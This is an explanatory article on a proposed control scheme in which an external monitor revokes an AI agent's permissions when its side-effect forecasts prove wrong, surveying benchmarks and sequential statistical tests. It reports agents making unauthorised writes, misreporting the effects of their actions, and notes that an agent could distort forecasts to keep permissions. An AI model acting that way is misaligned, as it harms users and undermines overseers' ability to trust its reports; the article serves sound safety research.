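# AI agents that restrict their own permissions when their side-effect forecasts prove wrong

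## What does it mean for an agent to restrict itself after wrong forecasts?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by acting on other systems, for example by editing a file or sending an email, whereas a chatbot only writes an answer. Most current agents are built around a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again.

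Agents also change things nobody asked them to change. One possible safety rule, the self-restriction rule, ties an agent's permissions to how well it predicts such changes. Before each action, the agent forecasts what else the action may change and how likely that is. Software compares the forecast with what happened, and an agent whose forecasts are repeatedly wrong loses permission to take that kind of action, at least until it has earned the permission back.

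Saying that the agent restricts "itself" is a little misleading, because an agent that resolves to stop deleting files can still delete them. In a workable version, the agent's wrong forecasts trigger the restriction, but an external monitor that checks the agent's actions and holds its permissions probably has to enforce it.

### Terms and a running example

A side effect is a change in the world that an action causes but the task did not call for, whether or not the change is bad. This definition follows *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a 2022 position paper by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise. In one of its examples, a robot truck leaks oil while driving to a factory, and the oil blocks the path of a beaver and a raccoon. The oil would be a side effect even if no animal ever came by. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian,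 Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses a narrower term, negative side effects, for changes that are both undesired and absent from the agent's model of its surroundings.

"Causes" also needs a definition. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) tests whether an action, compared with doing nothing, changes the odds of what happens next in an external system such as a database or a ledger. By that test, if a colleague happens to edit the same spreadsheet at the same moment, the colleague's edit does not count against the agent.

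An agent's action space is the set of actions it is able and allowed to take. A permission is an enforceable right to use one class of those actions. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) points out that a permission to send mail does not specify which mail. The permission covers the use of a tool but leaves out the consequences, which are what the owner cares about. The agent can supply some of this missing information with a side-effect forecast, in which it states before acting which side effects may follow and how likely they are.

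An office agent might have five permission classes: read, draft, edit shared records, send outside the firm, and delete. They differ mostly in how easily someone can repair a mistake. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tools similarly, into pure computations, reads, writes that someone can correct later, and destructive calls that nobody can undo. Editing a shared record is a write. Deleting one is destructive, and emailing a customer should count as destructive too. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) includes both sent messages and deleted records among the actions whose consequences can persist whatever the agent does next.

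Before each tool call, the office agent declares the changes it expects and states the probability that anything else will change. Suppose the task is to move a delivery date in a shared order sheet. The agent declares two changes, the date and the "last edited" stamp, and states a 2% probability that anything else will change. But the sheet also emails the supplier whenever a date moves. That email is a miss, meaning an observed side effect that the agent had not declared before acting.

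Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the office agent is well calibrated, about two of every hundred calls to which it gave a 2% chance of an undeclared change will cause one.

### Why agents fail to foresee side effects

An agent forecasts from a model of its surroundings, and that model is never complete. Klassen and colleagues describe two defects. The model may get the dynamics wrong and rule out a side effect that can happen, or it may lack the vocabulary to represent the side effect at all. The office agent might wrongly believe that this sheet sends no emails, or it might have no notion that sheets can send emails. In the second case, the agent can't list the supplier's email, however careful it is. It can still assign a higher probability to "something outside my list", which is a good reason to ask for that probability as well as the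 list.

Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that an agent's model is inevitably incomplete, because designers include what the task needs and leave out much of the rest. In their example, a robot must push a box across a room quickly. Its model covers the box, the route and the time, but not the effect of the box on a rug, so the robot takes the short route and dirties the rug. They consider it practically impossible to identify all such side effects at design time, so agents often have no information about them until after deployment. They also limit their methods to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. The self-restriction rule has the same limit, because it learns from wrong forecasts and the harm from those must be tolerable.

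Both papers concern planners with explicit models, which most office agents lack, but the same problem occurs in business software. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that assigns equipment to an employee. The software reports success but also silently changes the equipment's priority. As a result, a later transfer that looked fine breaks company policy.

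### The loop

Put together, the rule is a loop of seven steps.

1. The agent forecasts. It writes down its list and its number, and the monitor stores both so that nobody can revise them afterwards.
2. The agent acts, provided it still holds the permission.
3. Something observes what changed. The tool's own reply is not enough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe a database that marks an invoice as paid and returns success, while an automatic trigger in the same database also writes a notification that nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, finds the extra write by holding the transaction open and reading the audit records before anything becomes permanent.
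4. The monitor compares. EffectMatch allows three verdicts: the changes match, they diverge, or the evidence is too incomplete to tell. The last one is worth keeping, because a monitor that treats "saw nothing" as "nothing happened" will give agents credit they have not earned.
5. The monitor restricts. A trigger, the rule that turns a record of forecasts and outcomes into a decision, takes away a permission. The office agent might lose the right to edit shared records and keep the right to draft.
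6. The agent falls back. It still has a task to do, so it needs a fallback policy, the cautious behaviour it uses once an action is no longer allowed. It could write the proposed edit as a draft and ask a person to make it.
7. The monitor restores. After enough good forecasts, perhaps about edits that a person carries out on the agent's behalf, the permission returns.

### Scoring a forecast

A list is right or wrong, but a probability needs a score. The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

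Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. Say the office agent put 2% on an undeclared change. If no such change occurs, the score is (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004. If one does occur, it is (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604, about 2,400 times as much. (Some authors turn the scale round. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, subtract the average from 1, so that higher is better.)

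The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what it really believes. Suppose the true chance of an undeclared change is 20%. An agent that forecasts 2% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.9604 + 0.8 × 0.0004 = 0.1924. An agent that forecasts 20% has a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. The agent therefore has an incentive to forecast honestly, as long as the score is all it stands to gain or lose.

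A single score is weak evidence of how well an agent forecasts. An agent that correctly forecasts a 2% chance of a side effect on each of fifty calls will still see at least one about 64% of the time, so a trigger needs a statistical test to separate bad forecasting from bad luck. An average score is also hard to interpret alone. A perfectly calibrated agent averages 0.16 if it always forecasts 20% and 0.0196 if it always forecasts 2%, because outcomes are less predictable in the first case. Nor does calibration show that an agent can tell risky actions from safe ones. If a fifth of all edits go wrong, an agent that says 20% every time is well calibrated but doesn't help identify the dangerous edits. Rabanser and colleagues call the ability to tell them apart discrimination, and measure it separately.

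### Blocking one action is a different rule

The self-restriction rule differs from a gate, which checks one forecast before one action and blocks the action if the forecast looks risky. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes a formal version of a gate, in which the agent reports its confidence and an approval function converts the report into the chance that the action goes ahead. The coding agent in *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to its own actions. When it predicts that an action will fail, or will not commit to its own prediction, it samples alternatives and runs the one with the best forecast.

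The self-restriction rule instead depends on the agent's record, and it withdraws a whole class of actions. Suppose a gate stops any edit with a forecast above 10%. If the office agent forecasts 30% for an edit to an unfamiliar sheet, the gate stops that edit. The 30% may be exactly right, so there is no reason to take away the permission to edit. If the agent instead forecasts 2% for each of fifty edits and ten of them bring undeclared changes, the gate still passes all fifty, because it checks only whether each forecast is above 10%. The self-restriction rule would remove the permission to edit, because undeclared changes happened ten times as often as forecast.

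A deployment should probably use both the gate and the self-restriction rule, because the gate depends on accurate forecasts and the rule checks their accuracy.

### How much of the loop exists

No published system appears to run the whole loop. Most of the parts exist separately, and several come from fields with other purposes.

The closest match is CMAX, a planner for robots whose model is wrong in places, introduced in *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020). The robot predicts the next state, acts, and compares the result with its prediction. If they differ, CMAX raises the penalty for that action in that state to the total number of states in the problem, which is as much as a path through every state could accumulate. In large problems it also penalises the same action in nearby states, on the assumption that the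 model is probably wrong there too. The robot is still permitted to take the action, though, and will if every other route has a higher total penalty. CMAX also reacts to any sizeable prediction error, whether or not the error involves side effects.

Work on language-model agents covers either forecasting or restriction, but not both. The agent of Gao and colleagues predicts the state change before each action, and mismatches are used to improve its picture of the hidden rules and the software around it. Ge and colleagues check each forecast against real execution and use the result for training. Neither system takes permissions away. In EffectMatch, the application rather than the agent declares the expected outcome. The system compares this with the observed outcome and can roll back the execution, but each verdict applies only to that execution.

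Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, keep a trust score for each agent. Refused requests and anomalous outcomes lower the score, and with the default settings the agent loses write access after two anomalies in a row and goes into a sandbox after three. The agent states its purpose with each request but makes no prediction. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a policy that cuts authority as soon as a readiness score drops sharply and restores it one level at a time. They tested it only on simulated data, and their authority levels do not correspond to concrete permissions. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) applies a comparable score to software tools in telecom networks. In its worked example, a tool's trust score falls from 100 to 82 after its recommendations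 drift from their baseline, and to 72 after network performance declines.

Some older work uses a person's reactions in place of forecast errors. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), an agent learns from human feedback how independently it may act. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) uses a profile that sets the permitted levels of autonomy for each situation and action.

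The two halves look compatible because AGENTCAP already lets the surrounding software label each outcome, and "undeclared change" could be one of those labels. Nobody seems to have published a test of the combination.

### The case for the rule, and the doubts

The basic argument for the rule is that an agent that expected two changes and caused three has misunderstood something about the system it is working on, and the same misunderstanding may well affect its other actions there. The evidence is also fairly easy to interpret, because comparing a declared list of changes with an observed one doesn't require a theory of which changes are harmful. This is useful if designers cannot list the harmful ones in advance. The rule also catches an agent that is confidently wrong, which a gate lets through. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear systems often switch to safe modes when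 uncertainty passes a threshold. This practice is related, but it responds to present uncertainty rather than to a record of past errors.

There are serious doubts about this rule, however. Wrong forecasts may reflect the world more than the agent. Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that even an AI with a complete set of human values would cause side effects, because almost every real system is only partly observable. A rule that reacts to every surprise could then leave an agent unable to work. This has happened in robotics. The planner CMAX is guaranteed to reach its goal only if some route free of known prediction errors always remains. In *CMAX++*, Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev (2020) describe an arm that must lift a dumbbell heavier than its model assumes. The model mispredicts every lift, so CMAX avoids lifting even though the task requires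 it. CMAX++ lets the planner use such actions again once experience has shown how well they actually work. The rule also takes effect only after forecasts have failed, whereas Schimpf and Fluri want protection that works from an agent's first contact with the real world. This delay seems tolerable for edits to a shared sheet, which someone can correct, but much less so for deletions. Finally, the Brier score rewards honest forecasts, but that honesty may not last once permissions depend on the score, because an agent that benefits from keeping its permissions has a reason to distort its forecasts.

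## How well do current agents predict what their actions will do?

The self-restriction rule is worth building only if agents cause side effects fairly often and can forecast them at least a little better than chance. Researchers have measured side effects fairly directly, at least in office software, but most of the evidence on forecasting concerns whether an agent will finish its task. An agent can predict that correctly and still fail to foresee what else it will change, so these results are only a rough guide to how well it would forecast side effects.

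### How often agents change things nobody asked for

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks in email, calendar and ticket software. Each task lists the writes the user has authorised, where a write is any change to stored data, including a sent message. A program replays the agent's actions and counts every write not on the list as collateral damage, apart from trivial ones such as marking an answered email as read.

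In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's email complaining about a software timeout. The ticket system has an open ticket about the same complaint. The agent should only answer the email, but four of the eleven models also added a comment to the ticket. A test that checked only for the reply would have passed them.

The eleven models were GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and five Chinese models: Qwen 3.5 Plus, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5. Their makers have all released newer models since. Together, the eleven met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% caused collateral damage.

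That last figure includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two. The agent should ask which one the user means, so any write counts as damage. These tasks have no goal to check, and the program scores the goal as met whatever the agent does. As a result, they account for 192 of the 252 runs counted as both successful and damaging. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs caused damage, which is probably the fairer figure for an agent with clear instructions.

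Ambiguity raised the damage rate more than any other factor. Models wrote without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks, despite instructions to ask, while the damage rate on all other tasks was 8.4%. The rate was also higher when items were connected. It was 22.1% when the target belonged to something larger, such as a recurring meeting or an email thread, and 21.0% when related items were in different tools, compared with 9.4% when the target stood alone. When an ambiguous request concerned a thread or a series, models wrote without asking 76.1% of the time.

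The share of runs in which the agent caused damage also varied widely by model, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often (88.1% and 87.6%), but GPT-5.4 caused damage in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%. An owner who chose a model by its success rate alone would miss this difference.

People can reasonably disagree about what a user has authorised. Three annotators judged 106 of the writes. They reached no clear majority on 28, and their majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the other 78. Counting only writes visible outside the organisation lowers the damage rate from 15.2% to 7.6%. Each model also did each task only once. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents five times in each configuration, meaning the same task, model, instructions and time limit.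 In 42% of configurations, some runs finished and others did not. The total over 2,211 SABench runs should be fairly stable, but one model's result on a handful of tasks could easily change on a second try.

These figures don't measure how often misses occur. If an agent declares beforehand that it will comment on the ticket, the comment is a side effect but not a miss. But SABench counts only the agent's own tool calls, so it would not register an email that an order sheet sends automatically. Misses could therefore be rarer or more common than collateral damage.

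### Forecasts of success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimated the chance of success before the attempt, when it could read the code but not run it; during the attempt, when it saw the first agent's progress; and afterwards, when it reviewed the finished code change.

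All three models were badly overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks, but when it reviewed the finished patches, it estimated a 77% chance of success on average. Before starting, it estimated 99% on average, which left almost no room to rate some tasks as riskier than others.

The table compares the models. Discrimination here is the chance that the agent gave a higher estimate to a task it solved than to one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

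| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | Discrimination before | Discrimination after | Discrimination after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better when they estimated the probability of success before the work rather than afterwards, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On one task, about a dark mode for a web browser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of a setting's exact name. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The results are mildly encouraging for the self-restriction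 rule, which uses forecasts made before the action, but values between 0.53 and 0.64 are still low.

Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful for predicting failure. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on the tasks Claude went on to solve than on those it failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction just lowered all estimates by about the same amount, and applying a standard statistical correction to the ordinary reviews reduced the error to 0.01. A monitor could apply a similar correction to an agent that is always too optimistic, and might not need to take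 away any permissions. This kind of correction doesn't help when an agent gives safe and dangerous actions the same estimate.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether agents become more careful after seeing their own failures, without any enforcement. Each model was offered nine programming contracts in a row, and there was a 50% chance that it was able to complete any given one. A success earned one dollar and a failure cost one dollar. The model could decline a contract, and it saw the results of its earlier ones before deciding.

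The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts, and their profits rose considerably. These gains came mostly from accepting less work, and the models became only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned about nothing. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50% at the end. Feedback alone therefore makes some agents more cautious but not others, which is an argument for enforcing permission restrictions from outside the agent.

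Newer and larger models did not reliably forecast better. In a separate test on longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and that models with extended reasoning did no better than models without it. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now more than a year old.

### Forecasts of effects

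The rule needs an agent that can predict what an action will change, which is a different skill from predicting success. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) comes closer to measuring the first skill. The team trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to predict what a computer will return after each command. They then ran the model as an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and checked the explicit predictions in its written reasoning. The share that matched what happened rose from 69.9% before the training to 78.3% after it.

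One task was to set up a mailing list on a mail server. Before training, the model expected that it only had to route the list's addresses to the mailing-list program. But the server rejects unknown recipients before it checks the routing, and the model tried one routing setting after another until time ran out. The trained model predicted the rejection and changed the right setting.

About one in five explicit predictions was still wrong after the training, and the true rate of surprises may be higher. The percentages leave out steps where the model made no prediction, and the model chose when to make one. A prediction also counted as correct if it agreed with the terminal output, which often omits side effects. A model could therefore predict all the output correctly without foreseeing side effects such as the supplier's email.

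The Qwen Team also built a broader test from 2,170 recorded steps in terminals, web browsers, phones and other environments. Each model predicted the environment's response, and another model graded the prediction from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the real response. The team's larger trained model scored highest, with 58.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6. These scores suggest that frontier models from the first half of 2026 often got details wrong, although they are grades and not percentages of correct predictions. The predictions scored lowest on factual accuracy.

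*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Even newer models have appeared since. Each model carried out 100 household tasks in a simulator. Before starting each task, it forecast which parts it would complete. After each action, it judged whether the action had advanced the task, changed nothing relevant or undone something. The simulator sometimes interfered, for instance by making the agent drop what it was holding.

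The forecasts were too optimistic here as well, but the models' confidence helped distinguish right forecasts from wrong ones. When a right forecast was compared with a wrong one, the right one had received higher confidence 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. These figures are well above those for SWE-bench Pro, but the tasks differ too much to show that newer models have improved.

Models judged the effects of their actions less accurately than one might expect, given that they could see the results. They often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed, and they often missed losses. In one run, the agent dropped bread it was supposed to eat, noticed its empty hand, and concluded that it had eaten the bread, which was in plain view on the floor. In another, DeepSeek dropped a mop it needed and reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed. These errors also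 affected forecasts, as models tended to become more confident of finishing after a false report of progress. A monitor should therefore get its record of what changed from the software rather than from the agent's account.

None of these experiments scores side-effect forecasts directly. The closest is a smaller test in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, in which three models had to list all the writes they intended to make before making any. On 115 of the tasks, this reduced the damage rate from 24.3% to 13.0% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The drops for GPT-5.4 (from 18.3% to 13.0%) and Kimi K2.5 (from 25.2% to 20.0%) could be due to chance. A different instruction, to stop and ask before any write that reached outsiders or touched an item the user had not named, lowered the rates to between 5% and 12%, but it also lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

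Making an agent declare its plan seems to help a little, even with no penalty attached. The results cover only the damage, not whether the declared lists matched the writes. Checking that would not be hard, because SABench already records every write and someone could compare each list with what the agent went on to do. They would also need to ask for the probability of an undeclared change and add software that makes changes of its own.

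### Training an agent to forecast its own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to make better forecasts. The agent worked on household tasks in a text-only simulator, and at every step it stated the probability that the attempt would succeed. After each attempt, the training rewarded the agent for a good Brier score on each forecast. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

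Hathidara points out that much of this gain is less impressive than it looks, because only 5.7% of all steps belonged to a successful attempt. An agent that predicted a 5.7% chance of success at every step would have almost no calibration error, and its Brier score would be 0.057 × 0.943, or about 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so some did no better than this constant forecast.

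Training also raised discrimination over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. In a second simulator, it did show some of the latter ability early in an attempt.

Recognising hard tasks may be more useful for the self-restriction rule than telling a good attempt from a bad one, because the monitor mainly has to identify which classes of action the agent handles badly. A gate would need an agent that can judge individual attempts. It is unclear whether the training would work as well for side effects, which are more varied than success or failure. The agent in this experiment also had no permissions to lose, so it had nothing to gain from a false forecast.

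An easier remedy may be to give the agent more information about its task. Wiedmann and colleagues found that this improved calibration and affected results more than a bigger model or more time did. Some poor forecasting records may therefore reflect incomplete instructions more than a poor model, and a record built up under one set of instructions may not indicate how accurate the agent will be under another.

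### When decisions change and forecasts do not

An accurate forecast makes an agent safer only if the agent acts on it. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, gave 12 models questions that nobody can reliably answer in advance, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could answer with a probability, search the web or decline. They answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% of the time when it came with a professional-looking panel of market indicators. Yet the probabilities they stated hardly moved, with their average distance from 50% going from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

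The panel gave the models no good reason to answer, and their answers had an average Brier score of 0.281, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. In a related test, a panel of invented numbers had about the same effect as a real one, with answer rates of 36.8% and 37.6%.

This result calls for caution because it comes from one researcher's work on market questions, not side effects. The effect was also uneven. In the test with invented numbers, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for nearly all of it, while four models never answered and three almost always did. Giving an answer is also a weak kind of action, since an answer of "53%" is barely a commitment. When Aggarwal counted only answers at least 15 points away from 50%, the rate with the full panel was 7.5% instead of 54.0%.

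A small change in forecasts can also sensibly lead to a large change in decisions. Someone who accepts any bet with more than a 60% chance of winning will take one at 62% and refuse one at 58%. Barkan and colleagues saw something like this when several models accepted far fewer contracts after some failures, although their stated probabilities fell only a little. The models' decisions were still roughly what a cautious person with those probabilities would choose, but the probabilities were too high.

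In another variation, Aggarwal's instructions told the models to decide first whether a question could be answered at all. They called it unpredictable about 90% of the time, and then almost never answered it. The overall answer rate with the full panel dropped from 54.0% to 10.2%. This is Aggarwal's best evidence for a real gap between belief and action, because the models could evidently make the right judgment, but many did not use it unless told to.

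A trigger that only checks whether stated probabilities come true can miss a rise in expected harm. Suppose the office agent receives 200 doubtful requests a month and correctly states that each edit it makes has a 2% chance of an undeclared change. If it goes ahead with 6.5% of the requests, it makes 13 edits, and the expected number of undeclared changes is 0.26. If something in its surroundings leads it to go ahead with 54%, it makes 108 edits, and the expected number is 2.16. The expected harm is about eight times as high, but the agent is perfectly calibrated in both months, so its forecasts would not set off the trigger. To detect the difference, the monitor would also have to record how often the agent acts, asks and declines.

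## How can a system tell a bad forecaster from bad luck?

To judge an agent's forecasts, a monitor needs a reliable record of misses and a way to decide when there are too many to be chance. Reasonable methods exist for both.

### Recording a miss

Planning software has long compared an action's expected effects with its actual ones. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes a version in which the designer lists the variables that matter most and a monitor checks each one after the action. This finds expected changes that failed to happen, but it overlooks changes to unlisted variables, which the monitor can find only by comparing every variable.

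*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) checks for side effects in a benchmark of 224 office tasks. It copies every database table before the agent starts and after it finishes, then sorts the differences into rows added, deleted and modified. It ignores fields that change anyway, such as a "last updated" time. Any other difference that the task's author did not list in advance counts as a side effect, and the task then scores zero, however much of it the agent completed.

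To record misses, a monitor could compare the actual changes after every call with the agent's declared list instead of the author's. In the running example, it would find a new delivery date, a new "last edited" stamp and a new message in the outbox. The agent declared the date and the stamp but not the message, so the message is a miss.

The monitor would find the message only if its copies include the outbox. Agent-Diff runs on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and Pysklo and colleagues treat internal notifications as irrelevant to their evaluation. The supplier's email might well count as one. Each run also has its own copy of the software, so every difference must come from the agent, whereas in a real office colleagues edit the same sheets.

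EffectMatch, the database system described earlier, deals with both problems. It locks the relevant tables while the agent's change is pending, so no other edits get mixed in. It also blocks any action that could change something through a route it neither monitors nor blocks. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 12 business tasks with correct outcomes written out in advance. They introduced faults by omitting a write, repeating one, altering a value or changing an extra field. In 39 combinations of task and fault, the outcome was wrong, and they ran each combination three times. EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong outcomes and accepted all 36 runs without a fault. It also accepted 27 runs in which a repeated write didn't change the final state. The researchers chose the faults, so the test doesn't show how often real software has effects outside the area EffectMatch monitors.

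Forecasts about remote services are harder to check because most services can't keep a change pending for inspection. In a test on GitHub, the system read the data back afterwards and found that an issue's title was wrong, but it could not determine whether the agent's request had changed it. The monitor should count such a case as neither a miss nor a good forecast.

Zhang and colleagues insist that the agent must supply neither the approved outcome nor the evidence of what happened, since it would then be evaluating itself. The self-restriction rule can keep only the ban on supplying evidence, because the monitor is testing the agent's own declaration of what will happen.

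### Misses that are not the agent's fault

A miss shows that the declaration was incomplete, but someone other than the agent may have caused the error. Wei and Xiong propose that every tool come with an effect contract, a signed list of everything a given call could change, including changes in other people's systems. The list may include effects that don't occur, but it must not omit any that could. If the order sheet's contract leaves out the supplier's email, every agent that relies on the contract will make the same mistake. They therefore argue that the system should revoke a violated contract, not only block the call. Every later call that depends on the contract then fails until someone signs a new one. They have not measured how this works in practice.

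Contracts would give the monitor a fair way to assign blame. If a tool sends an email that the agent didn't forecast, the miss should count against the agent if the tool's contract listed the email, and against the contract if it didn't. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system with a similar separation. It records each mismatch between a tool's description and its observed behaviour as a fact, and a separate policy decides whether to reject, restrict, warn or block.

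A forecast can also miss because of how the agent expresses an action. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 640 edits to Python files under various disturbances. When an edit referred to line numbers and the file had shifted by one line, the edit silently corrupted the file 99.1% of the time. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced never caused silent corruption. An agent that used line numbers might have forecast the result correctly for the file it had read. It needs a better edit format, and restricting its permissions would not help.

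Delayed effects are harder to attribute because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a hidden effect may appear only several steps later, when more than one earlier action could explain it. In their system, a separate agent tests possible explanations in a fresh copy of the environment and accepts each one, revises it or leaves the question open. A monitor with access to a test copy could do the same before counting a wrong forecast against a permission class.

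### Five misses in fifty edits

Suppose the office agent makes 50 edits, gives each a 2% chance of an undeclared change, and has five misses. If its forecasts were right, the expected number would be one. Treating the edits as independent, the probability of exactly k misses is

P(k) = C(50, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(50 − k)

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k edits out of 50. The probabilities for zero to four misses add up to 99.7%, which leaves about 0.3% for five or more. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, although it isn't impossible. A firm with a thousand well-calibrated agents should expect about three of them to do this badly in their first fifty edits.

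This calculation assumes a single check, planned in advance, after fifty edits. In practice, the monitor would ideally check after every edit, so that a bad forecaster loses its permission as soon as possible. But each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever a well-calibrated agent would have less than a 5% chance of a record at least as bad as the current one. If the monitor checks only at the fiftieth edit, four misses trigger the alarm, and a well-calibrated agent has a 1.8% chance of a false alarm. If it checks after every edit, the chance of a false alarm within fifty edits is about 10%, partly because one miss on either of the first two edits is enough, and that chance keeps growing as the agent makes more edits.

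In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) measured how often seven widely available detectors raise false alarms. These detectors watch a data stream for signs that a model has stopped working well. Each simulated stream began with 2,500 observations during which nothing changed. With their default settings, four of the seven raised a false alarm in more than 90% of streams.

### A test that allows constant checking

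Some statistical tests stay valid however often the monitor checks. They use e-values, which are nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Here the hypothesis is that the agent's forecasts are right, so a large e-value is evidence that they are wrong.

A monitor can test an agent's forecasts by betting against them. It starts with one imaginary dollar and, before each edit, bets that the forecast is too low, at odds that would be fair if the forecast were right. If the forecasts are right, the monitor makes no money on average, so if its balance grows large, the forecasts are probably wrong. Statisticians call this running balance a test martingale.

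The monitor needs a rival hypothesis to bet on, for example that the true miss rate is 10%. After each edit, it multiplies its total by the probability of the outcome under the rival hypothesis, divided by the probability under the agent's forecast:

- after a miss, it multiplies by 0.10 / 0.02 = 5;
- after an edit without a miss, it multiplies by 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.918.

If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × (0.90 / 0.98) = 0.10 + 0.90 = 1, so the bet is fair. With five misses and 45 clean edits, the total is

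(0.10 / 0.02)^5 × (0.90 / 0.98)^45 = 3,125 × 0.0217 ≈ 68

This total is a likelihood ratio. The record is about 68 times as probable with a true miss rate of 10% as with one of 2%.

Ville's inequality sets the alarm level. If a bettor starts with 1 and makes only fair bets, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% limit on false alarms, the alarm level is 1/0.05 = 20, and 68 is well above it. The limit holds over the agent's whole working life, even if the system checks after every edit. In the first fifty edits, a well-calibrated agent has about a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm, compared with 10% under the repeated ordinary test.

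With these numbers, about 19 clean edits cancel out one miss. The alarm goes off if the third miss comes by edit 24, the fourth by edit 44 or the fifth by edit 64. If the agent's true miss rate is 10%, the alarm takes between 36 and 55 edits on average, so the owner has to tolerate about four or five misses first.

The forecasts can differ between edits. The monitor can replace 0.02 with the probability the agent stated before each edit, and adjust the rival rate to match. The edits can also depend on each other, as long as each forecast is right given everything that happened before it. Batches are an exception. If the agent submits ten edits at once and the same hidden email rule affects all of them, the monitor should count the ten misses once, because they come from one mistake.

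In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) developed e-values for testing calibration continuously and applied them to weather forecasts. In simulations, their tests detected bad calibration about as well as older methods that do not allow continuous checking.

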